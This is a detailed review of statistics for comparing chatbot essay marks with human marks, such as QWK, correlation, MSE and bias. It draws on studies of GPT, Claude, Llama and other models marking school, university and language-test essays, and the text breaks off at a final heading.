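A and B rank the essays perfectly, which is what matters when picking essays for a prize or finding the students who most need help. C makes ranking errors, putting about 23% of pairs of essays in the wrong order if the marks follow a bell curve. A is a safer choice than B, because rounding B's marks to whole numbers would turn many of its small differences into ties. Yannakoudakis and Cummins consider correlation suitable for judging how well a system ranks texts, but not whether it can assign grades, because correlation doesn't measure how well the system finds the boundaries between grades.

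Choosing between the markers is harder when marks are converted to grades. With boundaries at 40, 50, 60 and 70, as in British degrees, and the same bell curve, A puts nearly every essay one class too low. B gets the class right for everything between 50 and 69, about 68% of the essays, while C gets it right for only a little over half. But B never awards a first and would hardly ever give a mark below 50. C awards about the right number of firsts, though only 57% of the essays that deserve one get one. If the marks go straight to students, C is probably the better choice, because every student should be able to get a first. A teacher who cared only about the number of correct classes would choose B. B and C tie on MSE, so it doesn't help to choose between them, but C has a clearly higher QWK.

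A teacher who has marked a sample of the essays can use it to correct A and B. Adding ten to each of A's marks corrects them completely, and multiplying the distance of each of B's marks from 60 by 3⅓ corrects those, as long as they have not been rounded. No such adjustment can correct C, because the teacher cannot tell from its marks which ones are too high. A or B is therefore the better choice for grades when the teacher can make the correction, even though C has the highest QWK.

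A is the best of the four for feedback, if students know that its marks are ten too low. If a redraft is ten marks better, A gives it ten more marks and B gives it three more. C would give it a lower mark than the first draft about one time in five, if its errors on the two drafts are unrelated. D gives every draft the same mark. But most of the value of feedback is in the comments, which none of these statistics measure.

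### How often the choice of statistic matters

The imaginary chatbots are extreme cases, and for pairs of human raters the choice usually matters less. De Raadt and colleagues simulated pairs of raters who each sorted 200 cases into five ordered categories. They ran eight conditions 10,000 times each, with high or medium correlation and with equal or unequal means and spreads. They treated two coefficients as leading to the same conclusion if they differed by no more than 0.10. QWK and Pearson's r were always that close when the raters' means were equal, and in at least 92% of runs when the correlation was high and the means were half an SD apart. Pearson's r and Spearman's rho were that close every time. In the high-correlation conditions, neither plain kappa nor linear kappa was ever within 0.10 of QWK.

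They found much the same in real ratings by pathologists and classroom observers, and concluded that the choice among QWK and the different correlations did not really matter for their data. That is reassuring for human raters, who tend to have similar averages and spreads, but it does not apply to a chatbot whose average is one SD away from the human one.

Real chatbots can be nearly that severe. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which has a scale of 0 to 1,000. The human marks came from essay-correction websites. All 12 correlations with the human marks were between 0.47 and 0.56, but the models' average marks were as much as 219 points apart. These are five of them, with a last column that uses the equation to take out each model's bias:

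| Model | Bias | r | QWK | RMSE | RMSE without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 216 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 165 | 160 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 165 | 163 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 183 | 180 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 243 | 153 |

Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation of the 12 models, the two Llama models had the highest QWK, and Nova 2 Lite tied with Llama 4 Maverick for the lowest RMSE. QWK here is an average over the exam's five criteria, so it can't be calculated from the other columns. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest RMSE, but it would have the lowest if its marks were 189 points higher. Llama 3.3 would go from the sixth-lowest RMSE to the highest. A school that picked a model by RMSE alone would reject Sonnet 4.6, even though its main fault is easy to correct.

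### Stretching the marks

Correcting the spread of a chatbot's marks is harder than correcting their average. Suppose a chatbot's marks correlate with the human marks at 0.6, and the human marks again have a mean of 60 and an SD of 10. Because the correlation is imperfect, essays that the chatbot places one SD above its own average have human marks that average only 0.6 of an SD above 60, which is 66. The best guess for those essays is therefore 66, not 70. Doing this for every essay gives the least-squares marks, which have the smallest MSE of any straight-line adjustment. These marks are compressed, with an SD of 6 compared with 10 for the human marks.

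Keeping the order and the mean but changing the spread gives these results:

| SD of the chatbot's marks | MSE | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73 | 0.33 |
| 6 (least squares) | 64 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 68 | 0.59 |
| 10 (same as the human marks) | 80 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 100 | 0.59 |

MSE is lowest at an SD of 6, and QWK is highest at 10. Stretching the marks from an SD of 6 to 10 raises QWK from 0.53 to 0.60 and MSE from 64 to 80, but adds no information about the essays. Vaughn and Justice proved more generally that, for linear scoring models, the marks with the highest QWK are the least-squares marks stretched to the spread of the human marks, and that QWK then equals r.

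Wang and Dorans (2021), at the testing body ETS, reached the same conclusion in *Impact of Categorization and Scaling on Classification Agreement and Prediction Accuracy Statistics*. They found that giving predicted marks the same mean and spread as the human marks increases both plain kappa and QWK but makes the predictions less accurate. Sorting continuous marks into categories also changed every statistic they examined.

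Sunkavalli's results show the trade-off in real marks. Calibrating the models on 100 human-marked essays with a straight-line adjustment cut their average RMSE from 191 to 154. Replacing each chatbot mark with the human mark at the same position in the ranking cut it only to 178. Sunkavalli attributes the smaller improvement to overfitting, meaning that the second method followed the quirks of the 100 essays too closely. But that method also stretches the chatbot marks to the full human spread. With a human SD of about 180 and an average r of 0.515, the equation gives an RMSE of 154 for least-squares marks and 177 for stretched marks, so stretching alone could account for the whole difference.

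Which version is better depends on what the marks are for. Haberman (2019), in *Measures of Agreement Versus Measures of Prediction Accuracy*, stresses that the two kinds of measure have different uses. According to Wang and Dorans, agreement statistics suit two measures that are meant to be interchangeable, and prediction statistics suit cases where one measure is meant to predict the other. A chatbot that replaces one of two markers has to be interchangeable with a marker, so its marks need to be as spread out as human marks. If the aim is to estimate the mark a teacher would have given each student, the least-squares marks are closer on average.

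This choice matters most for the students at the top and bottom. With a boundary at 70, about 16% of the human marks are firsts. The stretched marks give the same share, but the least-squares marks give about 5%. A university could therefore reduce its average error while awarding fewer than a third as many firsts as the human markers would. Researchers have found that real chatbots compress marks, and when the correlation is modest, the most accurate marks may also be somewhat compressed.

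### Different scales and different essays

An MSE is hard to interpret without knowing the marking scale. The chatbot in the four-point grid has a much lower MSE than chatbot B, 0.62 against 49, but its errors are larger relative to its scale. Stretching the four-point scale to run from 0 to 100 multiplies each error by 33.3 and each squared error by 1,111. The grid chatbot's MSE then becomes 689 and its RMSE 26 marks, compared with 7 for B. This comparison is still rough, because markers on a 100-point scale may rarely use marks below 40 or above 80.

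A common solution is to divide MSE by the variance of the human marks. RSMTool subtracts this ratio from 1 and reports the result as R², the proportion by which the chatbot's marks reduce the squared error compared with giving every essay the average human mark. R² is 0.23 for the grid, 0.51 for B and C, and 0 for A and D. It can differ from the square of the correlation r, which is 1 for chatbot A. The two are equal only when the chatbot's marks are a least-squares fit to the human marks.

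Dividing by the variance has a cost, which r and QWK share: the result depends on how varied the essays are. Suppose a chatbot's mark is always the human mark plus a random error with an SD of 8, and it marks three sets of essays:

| SD of the human marks | MSE | r | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 64 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 15 | 64 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The chatbot is equally accurate in all three rows. In the first set, many essays differ by less than its typical error, so it often puts them in the wrong order. In the last, the differences are large enough that its errors seldom change the order. The same chatbot will therefore get a higher r on essays chosen to cover the whole scale than on a class whose marks nearly all fall between 55 and 70. QWK rises from 0.50 to 0.78 in the example from Doewes and colleagues for the same reason. Changing both marks for the third essay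 from 3 to 4 leaves MSE at 0.67 and raises only the error expected by chance.

One unusual essay can have the same effect. Suppose the human and chatbot marks for 49 essays both have a mean of 62 and an SD of 5, with an r of 0.40. Adding a blank script that both mark as 0 raises Pearson's r and QWK to 0.85, though the chatbot is no better at marking the other 49. MSE falls only from 30 to 29.4. Spearman's rho, if it was also 0.40 and there were no ties, rises only to 0.44, because it uses ranks and the blank script is just one place below the next essay.

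The rank correlation that Yannakoudakis and Cummins recommend reporting helps to show what kind of errors a chatbot makes. Low agreement with a high rank correlation suggests a chatbot like A, which puts the essays in the right order but makes large errors in the marks. If agreement is high but the rank correlation is low, the errors are probably small and among essays of similar quality. Reporting the bias and the SDs of both the human and chatbot marks would also help to distinguish a chatbot that marks too severely from one that compresses the range of marks.

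### Which essays are wrong, and why

Even all five numbers together don't show how large the error is on any individual essay. Chatbot C, with its RMSE of 7, could be seven marks out on every essay, or exactly right on nine essays in ten and 22 marks out on the tenth. With the errors suitably spread between high and low marks, the means, SDs, r, MSE and QWK would be the same in both cases. The MAE would differ, at 7 marks in the first case and about 2 in the second, but it would not show which students' marks had the large errors.

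Those students may have something in common. Suppose a tenth of the class writes in a second language, and C's marks are on average nine too low for them and one too high for everyone else. The overall bias is zero, and the unfairness accounts for only 9 of the 49 points of MSE. RSMTool checks for this by calculating how much of the variation in errors is linked to a student's group. That requires knowing each student's group, which may not be available in studies that reuse old collections of essays.

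These measures also don't show why an essay received its mark. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) objects that QWK and Pearson's r reduce coherence, grammar, factual accuracy and every other quality of an essay to one broad measure of agreement. In its tests, scoring engines still gave high marks with confidence after as much as a quarter of a response had been altered. An engine that does this could still have an excellent MSE, r and QWK on ordinary essays, because those essays are unaltered.

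## The view that chatbots agree with markers nearly as well as markers agree with each other

Two trained people who mark the same essay often disagree, so a fair test of a chatbot may be whether it agrees with a marker about as well as a second marker would. Some researchers think chatbots already pass this test or come close. Baffour (2023), in *AI can grade a student essay as well as a human*, wrote that artificial intelligence was "now as good as a human at evaluating a standard five-paragraph essay". Baffour had worked on the problem with hundreds of data scientists since long before ChatGPT, so the claim rests at least partly on systems built to grade essays. Tamara Tate, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told The Hechinger Report, an education news site, in 2024 that ChatGPT itself was "probably as good as an average busy teacher".

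Much of the appeal of chatbot marking is that it saves time. The Hechinger Report calculated that a teacher with six classes of 25 students who spends 20 minutes on each essay needs 50 hours to mark one assignment. A chatbot takes seconds per essay and does not get tired. Supporters also expect agreement to keep rising, because models are improving and clear criteria and a few marked examples should bring a chatbot's marks closer to human marks.

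### Three batches of school essays

Tate's comparison came from a study she ran with colleagues, *Can AI Provide Useful Holistic Essay Scoring?* (2024). They had GPT-3.5, the free version of ChatGPT at the time, mark three batches of essays by American secondary school students on a scale of 1 to 6. They told the model to pretend to be a teacher and gave it the rubric's criteria for top marks, but no marked examples.

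| Batch | Essays | Weighted kappa | Within one point | Within one point if every essay got a 3 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 493 | 0.52 | 76% | 68% |
| English | 344 | 0.23 | 83% | 83% |
| PERSUADE, a public collection | 949 | 0.52 | 89% | 77% |

The Hechinger Report highlighted the 89% figure and counted 943 essays in that batch. The last column estimates how much of such a figure comes from the shortness of the scale, using the mean and SD of the human marks and assuming a bell curve. On the English essays, ChatGPT came within a point of the human mark no more often than giving every essay a 3 would have. On the PERSUADE essays, it beat a constant mark by about 12 percentage points, which is a real achievement but much smaller than 89% suggests.

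Markers did far better than ChatGPT on kappa. Two markers of the history essays had a weighted kappa of 0.79 with each other, while ChatGPT's kappa with the human marks was 0.52. (The weights penalise large gaps a little less steeply than quadratic weights do, so these are not QWKs.) The markers gave identical marks to about half the essays. ChatGPT matched the human mark on 42% of the PERSUADE essays but only about 20% of the history essays. The history figure is low partly because the human mark was an average of several markers' marks and often fell between two whole numbers.

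Tate and colleagues say that ChatGPT had higher adjacent agreement than the markers, 89% against 74%, but those percentages come from different essays, and the 74% is doubtful. Elsewhere in the same manuscript, they report that markers in the history trial came within a point of each other on 1,019 of 1,104 essays, or 92%. That is more consistent with the markers' kappa of 0.79, which would be very hard to reach if a quarter of the pairs of marks were two or more points apart. If 92% is right, ChatGPT's 76% on the history essays is well below the markers' figure.

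In March 2024 the team also ran all three batches through GPT-4, which agreed with the human marks slightly better. Weighted kappa rose from 0.52 to 0.58 for most students, but only from 0.36 to 0.37 for those still learning English. Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang, of the testing body ETS, then described a larger test in a letter to The Hechinger Report, in which GPT-4o, a later model, marked over 12,000 essays from the same data. On a six-point scale, its marks averaged 0.9 points below the human marks and matched them exactly only 30% of the time. The prompts may have differed, so this does not prove that the later model was worse, but it does show that a newer model can still mark too severely.

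The claim that chatbots are consistent has better support. Tate and colleagues had the models mark 30 of the history essays three times each. GPT-4 repeated its own mark over 80% of the time, while two markers matched each other on 43% of the essays. A fairer comparison would have the same person mark the essays twice, because two people are bound to differ more than one model does from itself. Consistent marks can also be inaccurate, as they would be if a program gave every essay a 3. Tate and colleagues recommend ChatGPT for early drafts and advise against it for marks that count.

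### Two exam questions with opposite results

*Reliability of ChatGPT in automated essay scoring for dental undergraduate examinations* (2024) used essays by 69 final-year dental students at the National University of Singapore, who each answered two questions. Three lecturers and GPT-4 marked every answer out of 40. Staff wrote a detailed rubric for each question, then adjusted the prompts by testing them on five versions of a model answer, from very weak to very good.

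| | Question on infection | Question on trauma |
|---|---|---|
| Average human mark | 14.85 | 23.11 |
| Average ChatGPT mark | 14.54 | 18.62 |
| Pearson's r | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| RMSE (calculated) | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| QWK (calculated) | 0.82 | 0.38 |

The first three rows are the published results, with the three lecturers' average mark as the human mark. The last two come from putting the published means, SDs and correlations into the equation for MSE.

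The result on the infection question strongly supports this view. Correlations between any two of the four sets of marks, including ChatGPT's, were between 0.75 and 0.85, so ChatGPT's marks correlated about as well with the lecturers' as the lecturers' did with one another. On the trauma question, the lecturers' marks correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.83, but ChatGPT's correlated with each lecturer's at only 0.53 to 0.57. ChatGPT was also about four and a half marks too severe on that question.

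The researchers nevertheless reported "excellent" agreement on both questions, with intraclass correlations of 0.86 and 0.79. An intraclass correlation measures how closely several sets of marks agree. These combined ChatGPT's marks with those of three lecturers, so they could stay high even if ChatGPT marked poorly. A QWK of 0.38 better reflects how ChatGPT did on the trauma question.

The researchers suggest that the trauma question left more room for interpretation because it was broader and had a longer rubric with more complex medical terms. If so, clear criteria do help, but writing the rubric carefully was not enough to make them clear. ChatGPT also gave credit to a student who wrongly recommended scraping the bone to make it bleed, although incorrect statements should have earned nothing under the rubric.

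### What marked examples add

The best evidence for giving chatbots marked examples comes from *Rating Short L2 Essays on the CEFR Scale with GPT-4* (Yancey, LaFlair and colleagues, 2023). The researchers work for Duolingo, whose English test gives people five minutes to write a short essay. Markers assign each essay one of the six levels of the Common European Framework, from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most advanced, or one of two categories for unscorable work. The team compared the models' marks with one marker's on 1,175 essays.

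With no examples, neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 did better than a simple program that used only the essay's length. When the prompt included one marked essay from each of the eight categories, GPT-4 reached a QWK of 0.81. Duolingo's own scoring engine, trained on hundreds of thousands of essays, reached 0.84, and two markers reached 0.87 with each other. Adding more examples did not improve the results significantly. GPT-3.5 gained much less from examples than GPT-4 did, so supporters are right that a better model can make better use of them.

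Without examples, GPT-4 put most essays in the two middle levels, B1 and B2. With examples, it used the whole scale, though it still confused neighbouring levels more often than the markers did. The examples therefore seem to have helped largely by reducing this clustering in the middle. The example essays probably did not need to answer the same question as the essay being marked, because the test draws on a bank of about 700 questions and the team picked the examples at random. A teacher could perhaps use one small set of marked essays for many assignments.

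Yancey and colleagues chose essays so that every level was well represented, which tends to raise QWK for both markers and models. Agreement also varied with the writer's first language, from 0.66 for Telugu speakers to 0.89 for Spanish speakers. Part of that gap arose because the marks for Telugu speakers' essays varied little (SD 1.04), but some of it remained after the team corrected for this.

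They also tried a detailed rubric, and separately asked GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before giving a mark. Both helped when GPT-4 had no examples, but made almost no difference once it had one per category. Other tests of rubrics have also found limited benefits. Yoshida (2025) had four small models mark TOEFL11 essays with a full rubric, a simplified one or none. Three of the four were about as accurate with the simplified rubric as with the full one. Clear criteria may therefore matter less than supporters think, or a short rubric may be clear enough.

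Mizumoto and Eguchi (2023), in *Exploring the Potential of Using an AI Language Model*, had a GPT-3 model mark all 12,100 TOEFL11 essays without giving it examples. It matched the human level of low, medium or high on about 54% of them, the same share as a program that always answered "medium". Its QWK was 0.39, according to *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), and rose to 0.61 when the researchers combined its marks with linguistic features (measurements of the essay's language). The rise is not evidence that better prompting works, because GPT-3's own marks had not improved. Combining the marks with these features requires a statistical model fitted to essays that people have already marked, which is how the older scoring engines work.

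Fine-tuning means training a chatbot further on marked essays, which changes the model itself and not just its prompt. The same 2026 paper describes work by Wang and Gayed, who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 using 480 TOEFL essays on two questions. Their best version reached a QWK of 0.78 and beat both GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4 without fine-tuning. This is good evidence that marked essays are valuable, but little evidence of how well the chatbot a teacher opens in a browser would agree with markers.

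Marked examples still seem to help newer models. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) cites Huang and Wilson's comparison of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on American pupils' writing. Structured prompts and marked examples raised QWK and could bring the chatbots level with scoring engines, though Huang and Wilson still judged the engines "the most reliable".

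### Essays the models may have seen before

Chatbots learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If that text included an essay and its mark, a chatbot may partly recall the mark, and would then agree with markers more closely than it would on a new class's work. This may have inflated two of the most favourable results.

Koraishi (2024), in *The Intersection of AI and Language Assessment*, had the November 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 mark 55 essays from IELTS, an English test that universities and immigration authorities use. The essays were official samples of real exam answers, published on two IELTS websites and in a series of practice books. ChatGPT received no marked examples and no rubric beyond what it had learned in training. ChatGPT and the official examiners both gave an average score of 6.03. Weighted kappa between their scores was 0.81, with a 95% confidence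 interval from 0.73 to 0.90, and the intraclass correlation was also 0.81.

That is far better than GPT-4 managed without examples at Duolingo. IELTS may be easier for the model because so much has been written about it, and ChatGPT could produce a fairly accurate version of the rubric when asked. But the sample essays had been published with their marks and the examiners' comments, so the model may have been trained on those too. Even at face value, the figures imply sizeable errors. If the kappa uses quadratic weights, the RMSE is about 0.7 of a band, on a test that reports marks in half bands. Koraishi found much larger gaps between ChatGPT's marks and the examiners' on several essays, and concluded that ChatGPT should not replace examiners.

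The other result concerns ASAP, the American school essays that have been public since 2012. The Learning Agency's *Assessing ChatGPT’s Writing Evaluation Skills Using Benchmark Data*, which Baffour co-wrote, is undated but was online by April 2024. The team gave GPT-4 a few marked examples and had it mark about 300 essays. These are the QWKs, with an average added at the bottom:

| Essay set | GPT-4 and final human mark | GPT-4 and first marker | GPT-4 and second marker | The two markers |
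|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 2, overall quality | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 2, language conventions | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

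The Learning Agency reports a range of 0.67 to 0.84 and calls this comparable to a human. Its table includes two lower values, 0.66 and 0.55, but the averages of 0.72 and 0.76 are still close enough to justify "nearly". In four of the nine rows, GPT-4 agreed with the final mark better than the markers agreed with each other.

The comparison is a little generous to GPT-4. The final mark draws on both markers, so it contains less error than either marker's alone. Against single markers, GPT-4 averaged 0.69, which widens the gap from 0.04 to 0.07. The team also picked essays from across the range of marks, which tends to raise QWK. The markers' figures may not have had this advantage. They run from 0.62 to 0.85, exactly the range Shermis gives for the much larger ASAP training set, so they may come from that set instead. With fewer than 40 essays per set on average, the figures in any single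 row could also be quite inaccurate.

GPT-4 did worse on marks for separate traits. On set 7, its QWK with the markers for ideas was about 0.35, while the markers' QWK with each other was 0.70. For conventions, such as spelling and punctuation, its QWK was 0.18 with one marker and 0.26 with the other, while the markers' QWK with each other was 0.57. Results on set 8 were more mixed: GPT-4 agreed with the first marker better than the second marker did on five of the six traits, but it agreed with the second marker less well than the first marker did on all six.

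The Learning Agency itself suggests that GPT-4 may do well on data that leaked into its training. It also asked GPT-4 to split 300 PERSUADE essays into parts such as claims and evidence, a much less common task. GPT-4 found only 33% of the parts that people had labelled, while the best systems trained for that task found 78%. This gap is consistent with a leak but doesn't prove one, since splitting up an argument may just be harder than marking an essay. Familiarity with the essays also doesn't guarantee high agreement. When Shermis tried several ChatGPT-based scoring methods on ASAP essays, agreement came close to the markers' on some sets but was often lower.

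Duolingo's essays came from its own test sessions, not a published collection, so a leak into the training data is a much less likely explanation for GPT-4's 0.81 on them. The Duolingo result therefore supports this view more strongly than the IELTS or ASAP result does.

### Studies from 2026

Later models have had more help. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, used pupils' answers from the Massachusetts state tests. "Context engineering" here means giving the model everything a marker would have: the question, the official rubric and sample answers at different marks. The models did well in mathematics, where QWK ranged from 0.81 to 0.95. In English, where pupils wrote short essays and other responses, the results depended heavily on the model:

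| Model | Exact agreement | QWK | PRMSE | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading comprehension and analysis** | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.0% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 40.6% | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 26.4% | 0.56 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 1.44 |
| **Written expression and conventions** | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.0% | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 1.01 |
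| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.6% | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 | 30.9% | 0.50 | 0.23 | 1.02 | 1.49 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 26.6% | 0.39 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 1.50 |

PRMSE resembles R², but it compares the chatbot's marks with estimates of the true scores, meaning the average marks a very large pool of markers would give.

A QWK of 0.89 is higher than any the two markers reached on ASAP, but the pupils' marks were also unusually spread out. A QWK of 0.89 and an RMSE of 0.74 together imply an SD of about 1.6 points, if the model's marks had about the same mean and spread as the human marks. The widest SD in Tate's three batches was 1.25, on a six-point scale. The study doesn't report how well markers agreed with each other on the English answers, so it cannot show whether the models came close to that level of agreement.

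All four models had the same materials, yet GPT-5 did much worse than Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model from a different company. A rubric and examples are evidently not enough on their own, and a more powerful model does not always mark better. Tian and colleagues did not run the models without the extra materials, so their study does not show how much those materials helped.

The study lists 228 English responses, but each model's results cover only 110 to 128 of them. Models sometimes timed out or returned output in the wrong format, and the researchers warn that long or difficult answers may have caused more of these failures. That would make the remaining results look too good. Five of the nine researchers are affiliated with Colleague AI, an education technology company.

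*Exposía* (2026), a study of academic writing and peer feedback, tested more recent models. For Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, quadratic-weighted agreement with human ratings was mostly between 0.80 and 0.93. The study labels these figures agreement, not kappa, so they don't necessarily show near-human QWKs. Weighted agreement that isn't corrected for chance can be very high even when kappa is low. In Tate's batch of English essays, for example, weighted agreement was 92% while weighted kappa was 0.23.

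Baumartz and colleagues tested this view most directly. They used 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine, which two to five people had already rated on a total of 103 criteria. For each criterion, they measured how well the human raters agreed, then replaced one of them with a language model and measured agreement again. If agreement does not fall, the model fits in with the group as well as the person it replaced. They tried 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 523 prompt set-ups. The best combination maintained or improved agreement on 91 of the 103 criteria.

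This is impressive for models that a university can run on its own computers, without sending students' work to an outside company. But 91 is the result for the best of hundreds of combinations. With that many attempts, some will fit a particular set of answers well by luck, and the best combination's agreement will usually drop on new answers. A teacher would have to mark a sample of answers to find the best set-up for a new question, and Baumartz and colleagues say that checking against human ratings is still necessary.

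## The view that agreement is too low and too erratic for marks that count

Critics of chatbot marking argue that agreement with human marks is often weak on ordinary university coursework. They accept that some studies have found high agreement, but say most of it comes from language tests and public essay collections. Results also vary too much for a teacher to predict how closely a chatbot will agree with markers on a new assignment. Critics see this as a serious problem for marks that count towards a degree, though it may be tolerable for practice drafts.

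### Sixty-five studies and no average

The broadest evidence for this view comes from a review by Li and colleagues, who recorded QWKs from 0.00 to 0.97 and correlations from 0.05 to 0.91. Most of the QWKs are above 0.30, but they do not cluster around a typical value, and many are below the usual 0.70 threshold for scoring engines. Agreement can vary almost as much within a single study. In one study they cite, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompting method and the essay collection. In another, Pearson's r ranged from 0.05 to 0.83 depending on the model.

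To compare the studies, the team recorded one kind of statistic from each. They took QWK if a study reported it, Pearson's r if it did not, and Spearman's rho if it reported neither. That gave them QWKs for 38 studies and correlations for 22. The other five reported other statistics, such as an intraclass correlation. The team recorded the overall figure if a study gave just one, and the range if it gave several.

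This was a sensible way to organise the studies, but it doesn't make the numbers comparable. A chatbot's severity affects QWK but not correlation. Some studies published only their best result, while others published an average. Li and colleagues suspect that computer scientists, who often aim to get the most out of a model, are more likely to report the best case. They decided against calculating a pooled mean or median, so the review doesn't show what agreement is on average.

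The 0.97 at the top of the range is also doubtful. It comes from *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide* (2025), which reports a QWK of 0.767 and a Pearson's r of 0.357 for another of its models. QWK cannot be higher than r on the same marks, so the study must have calculated the two in different ways. It may have pooled essays from questions with different marking scales. A model can get a high QWK on such a mixture just by using the right scale for each question, and this may also have inflated the 0.97.

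Li and colleagues observed that studies of public collections such as ASAP and TOEFL11 tended to report higher agreement than studies of smaller classroom tasks, but they did not test this pattern. The difference could come from the essays, more careful human marking, or models having seen the public essays in training. Only seven of the 65 studies used essays that tested knowledge of a subject, as most university essays do.

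*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) briefly surveys classroom trials, whose results are similarly mixed. One pilot with 191 students found no significant correlation between AI and human marks, but evaluations that used structured rubrics across several courses reported high correlations.

### Sixty political science essays

In *Large Language Models in Student Assessment*, Lundgren (2024) had GPT-4 mark 60 essays from a master's course at the University of Gothenburg. The essays were research papers of about 3,500 words that teachers had marked on a scale of 1 to 7. Lundgren tried four prompts. The basic one gave only the course level, the subject and the scale. Another added a grid of marking criteria, and another added two marked essays, a 4 and a 7. The last combined all of this and added the distribution of marks to aim for.

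| | Average mark | SD | Exact agreement | Kappa | r | rho | RMSE (calculated) | QWK (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 4.95 | 1.47 | | | | | | |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 5.60 | 0.62 | 35% | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 1.56 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4, criteria | 5.03 | 0.45 | 25% | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4, two marked essays | 5.30 | 0.77 | 27% | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
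| GPT-4, everything | 5.17 | 0.81 | 27% | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.22 |

The last two columns come from putting the published averages, SDs and correlations into the equation for MSE.

Lundgren concluded that GPT-4 matches teachers' average marks but agrees poorly with them on individual essays. The figures usually quoted for this poor agreement, 35% exact agreement and a kappa of 0.18, come from the basic prompt, which was the only prompt whose average did not match the teachers'. Its average was 0.65 of a mark too high. The simple formula for kappa's standard error gives a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 0.33, so agreement was probably better than chance but still low.

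The verdict rested on exact agreement and kappa, which both treat a near miss as a complete failure. Lundgren suggests giving more weight to the correlations, which show some relationship between GPT-4's marks and the teachers', but none of the statistics shows a good result. MSE is less favourable than the correlations, since a program that gave all 60 essays a 5 would have an RMSE of 1.47, which is lower than GPT-4's with two of the four prompts and only slightly higher than its RMSE with the others.

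The best prompt depends on the measure used. The basic prompt had the highest kappa and rho. The prompt with two marked essays had the lowest of both, but also the highest r and QWK and the lowest RMSE. Its r was 0.43 and its rho 0.10, which suggests that a few unusual essays produced most of the correlation. Lundgren found that changing the prompt made no significant difference, but 60 essays are too few to rule out a useful improvement.

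The most detailed prompt told GPT-4 that its marks should have an SD of 1.5 and that it should not be afraid to give low or high ones. The SD of its marks was 0.81, so asking for a wider spread is evidently not enough to remove compression.

### Small errors without any skill

Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025) report an even weaker result in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*. They used 67 essays in Italian from a master's course in psychology at the Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore. Each student proposed a project to improve people's well-being, and the human mark was a total out of 30 for coherence, originality, feasibility and relevance to the theme. Five models each marked every essay three times on the same four criteria, without any marked examples.

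| | Bias | MAE | RMSE | r | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 2.80 | 2.94 | 3.64 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek v2 | 0.45 | 1.67 | 2.39 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.60 | 2.80 | 3.49 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | 1.38 | 1.98 | 2.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Mistral 24B | −0.71 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| 26 for every essay (calculated) | −0.34 | | 2.20 | undefined | 0 |

The verdict here rests on QWK, and the correlations support it. MAE alone could have led to the opposite verdict, because DeepSeek's marks were less than half a mark too generous on average and typically 1.67 marks out, on a scale of 30. But about half of the human marks were between 25 and 28, so any program that stays in that range will make small errors. As the last row shows, giving every essay a 26 would have produced a lower RMSE than any of the five models.

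Gaggioli and colleagues also checked whether each model agreed with itself. Its bias and MAE hardly changed between runs, and in the paper's introduction they credit the models with "high internal consistency". The marks for individual essays were much less stable. The team measured this with Kendall's W, which is 1 if three runs rank the essays identically and averages about 0.33 if the rankings are unrelated. For total marks, W ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 across the models. Even 0.42 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.13 between runs. The marks had many ties, which can lower W, so the models may have been somewhat more consistent than that. Still, a model that ranks the same essays differently each time has little chance of matching a marker's ranking.

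### Averages that match and essays that don't

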